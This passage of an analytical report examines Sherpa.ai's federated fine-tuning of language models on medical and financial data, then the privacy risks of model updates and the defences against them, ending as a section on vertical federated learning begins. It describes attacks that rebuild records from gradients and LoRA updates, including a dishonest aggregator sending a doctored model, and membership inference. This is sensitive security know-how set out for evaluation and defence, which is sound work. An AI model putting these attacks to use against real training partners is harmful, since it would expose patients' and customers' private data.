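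Training every parameter also requires several times as much memory as the model itself, because a node has to store a gradient for each parameter and usually running averages of earlier gradients.

Fine-tuning can avoid both problems because it starts from a model that already handles language well. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the original parameters and train a small number of new ones. Each node downloads the frozen model once and then exchanges only the new parameters.

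### LoRA, QLoRA and IA3

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. As the model processes text, it turns the words into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA is the same size as W. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. Sherpa.ai's researchers used r = 32 and α = 21. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

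A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 32, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. BA can make only a limited range of changes to W, but that is often enough to adapt a model to a new task.

QLoRA trains the same thin matrices as LoRA but compresses the frozen model, typically to 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. This saves memory at each node but doesn't reduce traffic, because the nodes never send the frozen model.

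IA3 trains scaling factors instead of added matrices. Each factor multiplies one of the numbers that pass through certain points in the model, so training can strengthen some signals and weaken others. Scaling the 4,096 outputs of the matrix above takes 4,096 factors, one sixty-fourth as many parameters as LoRA uses.

Federated averaging introduces a small error with LoRA. Each node's change to the model is the product of two matrices, B and A, but the aggregator averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately instead of averaging the products. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 at one node and both 3 at another. The two changes are 1 and 9, which average to 5. But the average B and the average A are both 2, and their product is 4. The error is smaller when the nodes' matrices stay close together, which is one more reason to keep local training short.

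### The models, the tests and the five nodes

The researchers used four public datasets:

- **MedQA**, questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient
- **MedMCQA**, more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams
- **FPB** (Financial PhraseBank), 4,840 sentences from financial news, which annotators labelled positive, negative or neutral for investors
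- **FiQA-SA**, financial headlines and social-media posts with similar labels

The researchers trained every model to reply with a single letter, either the correct option in an exam question or a code for the tone of a text. They left two of the nine models out of the financial tests because those two are designed for medicine.

The researchers divided each training set among five simulated nodes on one machine with four graphics processors. In each of four rounds, every node trained for one epoch and the aggregator combined the results with FedAvg. The pooled and single-site models also trained for four epochs. The researchers measured accuracy, traffic and memory use, and they say they tested no defence against leaks from the updates.

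The best medical model was II-Medical-8B, which the developer Intelligent Internet made by further training Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the results with LoRA for II-Medical-8B on the exams and Qwen3-8B on financial news:

| Model and test | Single-site | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B, MedQA | 65.9% | 74.0% | 71.4% |
| II-Medical-8B, MedMCQA | 59.3% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
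| Qwen3-8B, FPB | 69.1% | 87.2% | 86.3% |

Federated training scored lower than pooled training by 2.6 points on MedQA, 2.1 on MedMCQA and 0.9 on FPB. It achieved about two-thirds of the benefit of pooling on MedQA and about 95% on FPB.

### Traffic and memory

Fine-tuning II-Medical-8B with LoRA required 1.510 GB of traffic per round across five nodes. Each node received 0.151 GB and sent back the same amount, which would take about 12 seconds each way on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

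IA3 cut the total to 0.012 GB, or about 1.2 megabytes each way per node, but federated accuracy was 2.2 points lower on MedQA and 4.8 points lower on MedMCQA than with LoRA. The exact saving is uncertain because the reported total for Qwen3-8B with IA3 is 0.018 GB, although II-Medical-8B has the same architecture and should need the same traffic. IA3 reduces traffic by a factor of roughly 80 to 130, depending on which total is used.

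Few hospitals or banks would give up that much accuracy to save 12 seconds. Memory is more likely to limit them. On MedQA, LoRA used 35.9 GB of graphics memory per node, while QLoRA used 24.3 GB. QLoRA lowered federated accuracy by 2.8 points on MedQA but only 0.1 on MedMCQA.

### Nodes that differ by answer letter

The researchers made the medical data uneven by varying the proportions of questions at each node whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. Hospitals' data does not differ in this way, because the letter assigned to the correct answer on an exam has no medical meaning.

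The split may also have made the single-site models worse. If C is the answer to 60% of a node's questions, its model can reduce its training error by favouring C whatever the question, but this lowers its score on a test with a more even mix of letters. When the aggregator averages five models that favour different letters, their biases partly cancel out, so some of the gain from federated training may come from correcting biases that the split caused.

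The scores are consistent with this. On MedQA, three general models trained alone scored higher with IA3 than with LoRA, even though IA3 gives training less freedom to change the model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.6% with IA3 and 57.9% with LoRA. In pooled and federated training, all three scored higher with LoRA. Overfitting to a small set of questions could produce the same pattern, so the scores aren't proof.

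The researchers could have made the medical split more realistic by giving one node mostly surgery questions and another mostly pharmacology, since MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects. Their financial split, in which nodes have different shares of positive, negative and neutral texts, is more realistic because one bank may well receive more complaints than another. But they tested every single-site model on the common test set, and a bank deciding whether to join would also want to know how its own model performs on its own texts.

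### One run of each experiment

Federated training beat pooled training in 27 of the 96 comparisons and tied in two, even though pooled training has access to all the data. On FiQA-SA, federated training won 13 of 21 comparisons.

Some of this is probably chance. The researchers used one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so they didn't measure how much the scores vary from run to run. The FiQA-SA test set also seems very small. Nearly all the pooled and federated scores on it are multiples of 1/234, which suggests it has 234 texts. If so, classifying three more texts correctly would raise the score by 1.3 points.

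Training time may also have affected the results. Each node had about a fifth of the data and took about a fifth as many steps per epoch as the pooled model. All the models used the same learning rate, and over four epochs the pooled models may have started to overfit their training data. If so, better settings would have raised the pooled scores, and federated training lowers performance more than it appears to.

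Some of the differences between federated and pooled training are much larger than the 2.1 points that II-Medical-8B lost on MedMCQA. With LoRA on the same test, Llama 3 8B scored 4.3 points higher with federated training, while the medical model FineMedLM-o1 scored 11.9 points lower. FineMedLM-o1 did far better with QLoRA, which is normally slightly less accurate, so the LoRA result may be a failed run or a mistake in the table. With so much variation, a loss of two or three points for one model is only a rough estimate. Federated training's advantage over single-site training is more certain because it is larger and appears in every comparison, though they all use the same few splits of the data.

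### How good were the models before training?

The benchmark doesn't include scores for the models before fine-tuning, but other sources give them for three of the models. Intelligent Internet's description of II-Medical-8B-1706, the version that Sherpa.ai used, gives scores for that model and for Qwen3-8B. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on all of MedQA and on 1,000 MedMCQA questions.

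| Model | MedQA, untuned | MedQA, federated | MedMCQA, untuned | MedMCQA, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B | 88.6% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 68.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 65.1% | 58.4% | 71.0% |

All three models scored lower on MedQA after Sherpa.ai's federated training, and II-Medical-8B lost 17 points. Much of the loss probably comes from how the models answered. Intelligent Internet trained II-Medical-8B to write long chains of reasoning and recommends asking it to reason step by step, but Sherpa.ai trained it to give a letter straight away. A question about a patient's symptoms, test results and treatment often takes several steps of reasoning, so an immediate answer is more likely to be wrong.

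Most MedMCQA questions test a single fact and require less reasoning, and the dataset has far more training questions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.6 points on it and Qwen3-8B gained 5.3, the benchmark's best evidence that the training taught the models something useful. II-Medical-8B gained nothing, perhaps because it had little left to learn from these questions. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B*, which describes the previous version, lists 183,000 training examples generated from MedMCQA and 10,000 from MedQA. The newer version was also trained on material based on both datasets. The model had therefore already seen most of the "private" questions on the five nodes, though the developer says it removed any overlap with the test questions.

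The untuned scores also weaken the comparison with single-site training. After single-site training with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.9% on MedQA and 54.7% on MedMCQA, both below its untuned scores. II-Medical-8B fell even further. A hospital that trained alone on these questions would have scored higher with the unchanged model. To measure what the training added, the researchers would need to test each untuned model with the same prompts and one-letter answer format.

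### FlowerTune and the choice of model

An earlier benchmark shows how much the scores depend on the match between training and test questions. In *FlowerTune*, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 26 models with up to 14 billion parameters in four fields, which were general knowledge, finance, medicine and programming. They divided the data among 10 to 50 simulated nodes, a fifth of which took part in each of 15 rounds. Unlike Sherpa.ai's researchers, they used different datasets for training and testing. For example, they trained the medical models on flashcards and tested them on exam questions.

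Three models appear in both benchmarks. FlowerTune used DoRA, a close relative of LoRA, so the comparison with Sherpa.ai's federated LoRA scores is only approximate:

| Model | MedQA, FlowerTune | MedQA, Sherpa.ai | FPB, FlowerTune | FPB, Sherpa.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.3% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.6% | 53.2% | 32.0% | 83.1% |

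The gap is largest for Llama 3.1 8B, but it isn't a reliable measure of the difference in medical knowledge. FlowerTune's version scored 17.8% on MedMCQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to answer in the format the scoring program required. Sherpa.ai trained on questions in exactly the test's format, which teaches a model that format along with the subject. A hospital can't count on the same advantage, because real requests vary much more than exam questions.

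Gao and colleagues also found that the choice of model affected scores far more than the rule for combining updates. Average medical scores ranged from 10.8% to 62.3% across 13 models already trained to follow instructions, but only from 22.7% to 25.0% across four combining rules tested on one version of Qwen2.5 7B. The main results don't include untuned models or models trained on pooled or single-site data, so FlowerTune can help people choose a model but can't be used to measure how much federated training improves it.

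### Clinical notes from several institutions

Li and colleagues provide better evidence about training, because their data vary as records from different hospitals do. They used notes from several American institutions, most of them from established research collections. They trained models to find medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in the text and to link related items, such as a test and its result. One institution's notes were much longer than the others', and some collections lacked whole types of information.

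The team measured performance with the F1-score, whose strict version required a model to mark exactly the same words as the human annotators. On intensive-care notes from the MIMIC-III collection, untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.345 at finding the items. With data from three sites, models trained at a single site averaged 0.775, compared with 0.803 for federated training and 0.840 for training on pooled data. The single-site average includes models trained at one institution and tested on another's notes, so it understates how well a hospital's model would do on that hospital's patients.

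Federated training helped more with linking the items, which is the harder task. With two sites, the MIMIC-III score was 0.203 for the untuned model, 0.648 with single-site training and 0.860 with federated training.

The researchers then tested the three-site model on notes from Yale New Haven Health, which had taken no part in training. It scored 0.730, compared with 0.397 for the untuned model and 0.733 for one trained on pooled data. The test closely resembles what a hospital would face if it adopted a model trained elsewhere, but it was small, covering 291 sentences from four patients' records.

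Adding nodes did not always improve results. When a third site joined, the score for finding items in MIMIC-III fell from 0.850 to 0.803 with federated training and from 0.856 to 0.840 with pooled training. When the researchers simulated ten nodes by shuffling the notes among them, federated training scored 3.9 points lower than pooled training at finding items and 7.5 points lower at linking them.

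Some of the gain over untuned models probably comes from learning the annotators' habits. GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 0.602 on one collection under strict marking, but 0.834 when partial overlaps counted as correct. It had found most of the items but drawn their boundaries differently, for example by leaving "severe" out of "severe chest pain". A hospital might correct much of this by putting the annotation rules and a few examples in the prompt, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

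### Small tuned models and strong general ones

General models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and there is now little reason to fine-tune a model for exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports that general models scored between 78.3% and 96.9% on the full MedQA test without fine-tuning, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scoring highest. Sherpa.ai's best federated model scored 71.4% on the same test.

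Hospitals often can't send patient records to an outside company's model. They can run an untuned open model on their own machines, though the restriction is a common argument for training a small one of their own. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about the size of the larger models in Sherpa.ai's benchmark, scored 91.9% on MedQA and 74.1% on MedMCQA without further training. It beat untuned Llama 3.1 8B by 24 points on MedQA, while II-Medical-8B scored 5.5 points higher with federated training than with single-site training. For exam questions, a hospital would gain far more by switching to a newer model than by joining a federation to tune an older one.

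Untuned models also do well on some practical tasks. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four models that choose among fixed answers without writing out any reasoning. They compared the best of the four for each task with the best published result, and it did as well or better on 13 of 26 text tasks. In identifying the stage of lung cancers from scan reports, it was 78% accurate, compared with 67% for models fine-tuned on that task. Two of the four models are open and can run inside a hospital. But the best model for a task was often one of the two closed ones, so a hospital limited to the open models would probably get somewhat worse results.

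Private data could still improve a model despite these results. Exam scores are a poor guide to clinical work, and MedQA has been public for years. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, average accuracy across three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests they had seen some of them before. But memorization doesn't explain most of the scores, since accuracy was only about 7 points lower on the questions a model couldn't reconstruct.

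In the same experiment, Google's medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the two largest drops, losing 40.0 and 37.6 points without the answer choices. The researchers suggest that medical training had made these models rely more on the options, although the pattern did not hold on one of the three exams. Sherpa.ai's method could have the same effect because it rewards a model only for picking the right letter.

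Private records are more likely to help where untuned models are weak. In tests by Yang and colleagues, triage nurses judged the urgency of emergency cases with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for the best model. On the same exam questions, one of the open models scored 93% in English but 54% in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Hospitals hold triage decisions and local-language notes that never appear on the public web, but each hospital may have too few to train on alone. It is still unclear whether federated training would close these gaps.

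Sherpa.ai's benchmark can't settle the matter because its experiments use public questions, although its title refers to private data. The most useful next experiment would start from a strong current model, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, and use unpublished records from several hospitals. It would compare the untuned model, given good instructions and examples, with single-site and federated versions on each hospital's new cases. Training would need little computing, since Li and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model across three sites in about seven hours of GPU time, with 14 GB of memory. Labelling the records and getting each hospital's approval would cost far more than the computing.

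## What model updates can reveal, and how they are protected

Before a hospital approves a federated project, its lawyers and security staff need to know what the aggregator, the other nodes and users of the finished model could learn from the hospital's updates. In the simplest case, anyone who sees an update can reconstruct a record exactly.

### From a gradient back to a record

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from age (x₁) and the number of previous hospital stays (x₂). It multiplies each by a parameter called a weight and adds a third parameter, the bias:

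z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b

This is a linear layer, a building block of most neural networks. The error term, δ, is the rate at which the model's error changes as z changes. A small increase in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δ·x₁. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is δ·x₂. Increasing b raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is δ.

Suppose a node trains on one patient and sends gradients of 17 and 1 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 34 and 2, so the patient is 34 years old and has had two previous stays. Sending the changed parameters instead would not hide this, because in a simple training step the node multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, which cancels out in the division.

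Larger batches make individual records harder to recover. If the batch also includes a 50-year-old with no previous stays and an error term of 0.25, the gradients add up to 29.5 for age, 1 for previous stays and 0.75 for the bias. Dividing the first two by the third gives an age of 39.3 and 1.3 stays, which matches neither patient. But a layer usually has many outputs, each with its own weights and bias. If one output responds to only one patient in the batch, dividing its gradients in the same way still gives that patient's record exactly.

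Taking several local training steps before sending an update makes the attack even harder, because the node sends only the total change and each step starts from different parameters. Depth also makes it harder, because later layers receive processed data instead of the original record. In the collagen study, for instance, the trained layers received lists of image features, so simple division could at best recover one of those lists.

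### Rebuilding images

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from gradients. When division fails, the attacker usually searches. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe the standard method. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient is close to the one the node sent. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x and y that minimise

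d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*))

where x* and y* are the real image and its label, ∇L is the gradient and d measures the difference between two gradients.

Early demonstrations used small, simple networks. Valadi and colleagues attacked modern ones under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and its label already known. They tested five networks designed for full-size photographs and recovered a partly recognisable image from only one. They recovered traces of colour from two others and little but noise from the remaining two. Three object-detection models also resisted the attack when trained in the normal way.

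A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly, so the researchers also tested whether the gradients of the object-detection models pointed towards the real image. They moved in small steps from noise to the real image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. In 88% to 97% of cases, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the real image did. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had almost no guidance towards the real image.

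The researchers conclude that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely in modern image systems. Five of the seven work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software. The researchers acknowledge that their result does not cover an aggregator that tampers with the model, or an attacker who has already trained an image generator on similar pictures. They also leave open whether it holds for text or tables.

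Small design choices can determine whether an attack succeeds. Valadi and colleagues recovered images from one version of an 18-layer network but not from another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block. *CENSOR* (2025) reports tests of five attacks and concludes that the threat lies mostly in the first few epochs of training. If the same holds for language models, short fine-tuning runs such as Sherpa.ai's, with four epochs in all, would fall largely within that period.

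### Rebuilding text from LoRA and adapter updates

Text can be easier to recover than images because an attacker can test guesses. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, used this against adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. Their attacker is an aggregator that follows the rules but studies what it receives. It checks every token on the list against the gradients to find those that appeared in the batch, then assembles them into sentences, discarding combinations that are ungrammatical or do not fit the gradients. The attack recovered the text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 examples, including with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, it depends on the adapters' design, and the researchers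 say it would not directly apply to other parameter-efficient methods. Sherpa.ai's benchmark used LoRA, QLoRA and IA3.

An earlier attack called DAGER can work on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of the LoRA matrices. Sherpa.ai's researchers used rank 32 and batches of four texts, each up to 512 tokens long. A single exam question about a patient would usually exceed 32 tokens.

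Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, removed that limit by assuming a dishonest aggregator. It sends the nodes a doctored copy of the frozen model, along with doctored LoRA matrices. These make the gradient for each column of the matrix B depend almost entirely on one token, which the aggregator can then read off. One block of the model reveals as many tokens as the rank, so the attacker uses several blocks. The researchers tested the attack on five text collections with rank 4 and short texts of 16 tokens:

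| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 98–100% |
| 16 | 86–91% |
| 32 | 60–66% |
| 64 | 42–52% |

The doctored model is useless for its real task, so a node that monitors its training error might detect the tampering, but the attack needs only one round. A better precaution is to download the frozen model from its developer and check that the file is unchanged, which would block this attack because it relies on altered frozen parameters.

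Both studies mainly attacked gradients from a single batch. In Sherpa.ai's benchmark, each node trained on its whole share of the data before sending an update, which took thousands of steps for the larger set of exam questions. Recovering text from such an update should be much harder. But researchers have developed attacks that combine leaks from several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), so a test of one round may understate the risk.

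### What the finished model reveals

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. For example, a person whose cells appear among the patients in the collagen study has a rare muscle disease. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the attacker can guess that every record with a small error was in the data.

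*Res-MIA* (2026) reports that this simple test scored an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, on a federated model trained on small photographs. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the training images, it also wrongly flagged 38% of the others. Suppose an attacker with a test this accurate checked 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in a hospital's training data. It would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag about 3,760 others, so only about 2% of the people it flagged would be in the data. The test is more useful to an attacker who already has good reason to think a particular person is in the data.

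*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports experiments on Texas100, a set of hospital records. When the nodes' data were similar, an attacker who only observed federated training identified members with 64% accuracy. An active attacker, who also sent manipulated updates, reached 90%.

Language models can also repeat parts of their training text. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, mixed 1,304 medical records from 296 patients into the training data of three simulated nodes. After five rounds, they gave the model the beginning of a passage from a record and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. Training with LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with training every parameter, but did not eliminate it. Longer prompts and records that appeared several times in the data increased memorisation.

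Sherpa.ai's benchmark probably carried less of this risk, because its researchers trained the models to produce only the answer letter, not the question. A hospital that wanted a model to write clinical notes would have to train it on longer passages.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the aggregator learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B choose 20, A and C choose 11, and B and C choose 4. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

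| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20, +11 | 36 |
| B | 7 | −20, +4 | −9 |
| C | 9 | −11, −4 | −6 |

The three numbers add up to 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols choose masks from such a large range that each masked update looks random. With FedAvg, each node multiplies its parameters by its number of records before masking them, and the aggregator divides the sum by the total number of records.

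If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, some masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols give the other hospitals a way to remove them. Masking and recovery add messages and computation. The aggregator also can no longer inspect individual updates, which makes it harder to catch a node that sends corrupted ones. Secure aggregation does not change the finished model, so it does not prevent membership inference by the model's users.

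In *ERIS*, Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative that uses fewer resources, in which several aggregators each receive a different part of every update. Together they produce the same model as ordinary averaging, and none of them sees a complete update unless they collude. But even one part can reveal private data, since an aggregator that received the gradients 17, 1 and 0.5 from the earlier example could work out the patient's record.

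### Why two nodes can't hide their updates from each other

With only two nodes, as in the collagen study, each can calculate the other's update from the average. Suppose hospital A has 100 records and an update of 5, and hospital B has 300 records and an update of 7. The weighted average is 6.5. A knows the average, its own update and, normally, how many records each hospital has, so it can calculate

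(400 × 6.5 − 100 × 5) / 300 = 7

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this. It hides B's update from the aggregator, but A receives the average as the new model and can do the subtraction itself. No form of encryption can help if both hospitals receive the exact average.

Adding a third hospital solves the problem only if no two of them share their updates with each other. In a network of any size, all the nodes but one can combine their updates to work out the last node's update from the average. Hospitals that do not fully trust their partners therefore need to limit what can be learned from the average itself.

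### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does this by adding random noise. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, gives the standard definition. A training procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

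Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Practical methods usually also allow a very small probability, called δ, that the limit fails.

The strength of the protection depends heavily on ε. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who thought it equally likely that a patient was or was not in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the model. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the attacker could become up to 99.995% sure. With ε = 200, the factor has 87 digits. Real attacks usually do less well than these worst cases, but a promise of "differential privacy" guarantees very little unless the company states ε.

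To train with differential privacy, a program usually limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the total. The guarantee applies per record, so if each image counts as a record and ε = 1, someone with 39 images in the data, like one volunteer in the collagen study, is protected only at ε = 39.

The US standards agency NIST ran a public test of these guarantees in 2025. Four nodes trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 genetic variants. In De Carvalho Bertoli's entry, the assumed attacker was the aggregator, with help from one node. The attack combined seven membership tests with each model's error on the record being tested. It was the most accurate entry against models with no differential privacy and those with ε = 200, but not against those with ε = 10. At ε = 200, it found measurable leakage after a simpler attack had failed.

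The nodes had few plants but a huge number of variants for each, which makes it easy for a model to memorise individual records. Rare-disease projects can have the same problem. The test was small, though, with 73 records in the final challenge.

The noise reduces accuracy, most of all for small datasets. If a node publishes the average of n measurements that each range from 0 to 1, one record can change that average by at most 1/n, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/(nε). At ε = 1, that is about 0.04 for 27 records, the number of training images UCL had, and about 0.000002 for 418,000 records. A model has many parameters and trains over many rounds, and every release uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the noise in real training is much larger.

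Abadi and colleagues introduced the usual method of training with differential privacy in 2016. At ε = 8, it lowered accuracy from about 98% to 97% on handwritten digits and from about 80% to 73% on small colour photographs. Methods have improved since, but they still reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy protected adapter updates better than deleting parts of the gradient did, but it damaged the model so much that they considered it impractical.

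In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* (2026), Sharma, Pajula and colleagues tested the method on 660,427 Swedish patient records, divided among four nodes that represented counties. The models predicted who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. The noise harmed a logistic regression model more than a small neural network, so a large dataset and a simple model do not guarantee a negligible loss of performance.

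### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. An aggregator can add an encrypted 5 to an encrypted 7 and get an encrypted 12 without learning any of the three values. Sharma and colleagues also tested this approach. Each node encrypted its update, the aggregator combined the encrypted updates, and the nodes decrypted the result. Performance was comparable to training on pooled data because the method adds no deliberate noise.

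Encryption requires extra computation and makes messages larger. Sharma and colleagues measured a clear overhead, especially for the neural network, although it had only 66 parameters. A LoRA update in Sherpa.ai's benchmark has tens of millions, so their results are weak evidence of how practical encryption would be for language models. If all the nodes share one decryption key, an aggregator that gets it from one dishonest node can also read everyone's updates.

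Trusted hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside. The nodes can check which program is running there before they send their updates. This avoids most of the extra computation needed to work with encrypted numbers, but it requires special processors, and the protection depends on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody finding a flaw in the design. Like encryption, it protects the updates on their way to being averaged but doesn't protect the average itself.

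### Sherpa.ai's promises and its published tests

Sherpa.ai tells customers that federated learning is not enough by itself. It says its platform adds differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. It offers to add noise to the records, to each node's parameters or to the aggregator's combined result. It also advertises defences against attempts to corrupt the shared model through its nodes.

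These are the right kinds of protection, but some of the company's claims go too far. It says that only its platform can add noise at the aggregator without reducing accuracy. On a large dataset the loss may be too small to notice, but no method can guarantee that, because limiting the influence of each record also limits what the model can learn from unusual ones. Another drawback of adding noise at the aggregator is that the aggregator sees the original updates first, unless the nodes also use secure aggregation or something similar.

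The company also says it has eliminated membership inference attacks. Differential privacy can make such attacks less successful, but it rules them out only at ε = 0, when the model can learn nothing from the data. Sherpa.ai gives no value of ε with this claim and no results from attacks on its models.

Sherpa.ai's two application papers acknowledge the risks but test none of the protections against them. Brull and colleagues name membership inference, gradient leakage and model inversion, the reconstruction of training data or typical examples from a model. They write that a privacy-preserving platform "addresses these challenges", but their study describes only ordinary federated averaging between two nodes. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* states more openly that updates may leak information through gradient inversion and other attacks, and that differential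 privacy, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and cryptographic protocols were outside its scope.

The scores in both papers therefore come from training without added noise. Secure aggregation or encryption should leave them almost unchanged, but differential privacy could lower them, perhaps substantially in the collagen study, where UCL had so few images. A hospital considering the platform would need to see accuracy and attack results from the same trained model, with the value of ε stated. Vertical training needs separate tests because a partner may infer outcomes, such as who defaulted on a loan, from the numbers the organisations exchange.

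### Are updates and models personal data?

Sherpa.ai presents compliance with data-protection rules as a result of keeping records on their owner's servers. The Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, reached a less reassuring conclusion in March 2023, after advising two public health-care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. The providers wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

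IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it also found that the providers would disclose personal data to each other when they combined their models, because either could use membership inference or model inversion to obtain information about the other's patients. IMY accepted that such attacks would be cumbersome, but still treated the exchange as a disclosure. It noted that patient data in Swedish health care is generally secret, and did not decide whether any exception to that secrecy would apply.

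The authority limited its finding to this case and said that other forms of federated learning might lead to a different answer. The project had only two participants, so each could have worked out the other's update. A larger federation with strong noise would have a better argument. AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the project, reads the finding more broadly in *When will AI model reveal your sensitive data*. It says IMY considered it infeasible to assess how likely a model was to leak, so such models must be treated as personal data. The centre later developed LeakPro, a project on measuring that risk.

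The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, also favours a case-by-case approach. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models in general, it said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous therefore has to show that the likely attacks fail, and cannot rely only on the fact that the records never moved.

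Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish health-care project was not extended after IMY's review. They add that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided organisations assess the specific risks.

*Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, a response to IMY's report, describes experiments with differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption and calls the encryption promising. Encryption would protect the updates from an outside aggregator. But if both hospitals could decrypt the shared model, each could still attack it for information about the other's patients, which is IMY's main concern.

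## Training when each organisation holds different facts about the same people

Suppose a bank wants to predict which of its credit-card customers will fail to pay next month. It knows their debts and who has defaulted before. An insurer has other useful facts about some of the same people, such as missed premiums and recent claims. The two companies could use vertical federated learning to train a model on both sets of facts, but they first have to work out which of their records describe the same person.

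Sherpa.ai's researchers published a way to train with very few messages in October 2025 and a way to match the records in April 2026.

### Matching the customers

The simplest approach is for both companies to run their customers' phone numbers through the same hash function, which turns each number into a code that is hard to reverse, and compare the codes. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) warns that this is not safe enough. There are few enough phone numbers that the insurer could hash every possible one and look up the bank's codes in the results.

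Private set intersection prevents this with secret keys. A common version uses the fact that raising a number to two powers in turn gives the same result in either order. Suppose a customer's identifier is 2, the bank's secret power is 3 and the insurer's is 5, and both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The bank turns 2 into 8, and the insurer turns 8 into 16. In the other order, the insurer turns 2 into 9, and the bank turns 9 into 16. The companies exchange their coded lists, apply their own power to the list they receive, and compare the finished codes. A customer of both companies has the same code on both lists. Real systems use far larger numbers, so neither company can work out the other's secret power.

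The bank cannot identify the insurer's other customers, but both companies learn which customers they share. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, argue that this alone prevents many banks and hospitals from using the technique, because they are not allowed to disclose who has an account or is a patient. If the bank's partner were a cancer clinic, the bank would learn from each match that a customer had been treated there.

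### Hiding which customers are shared

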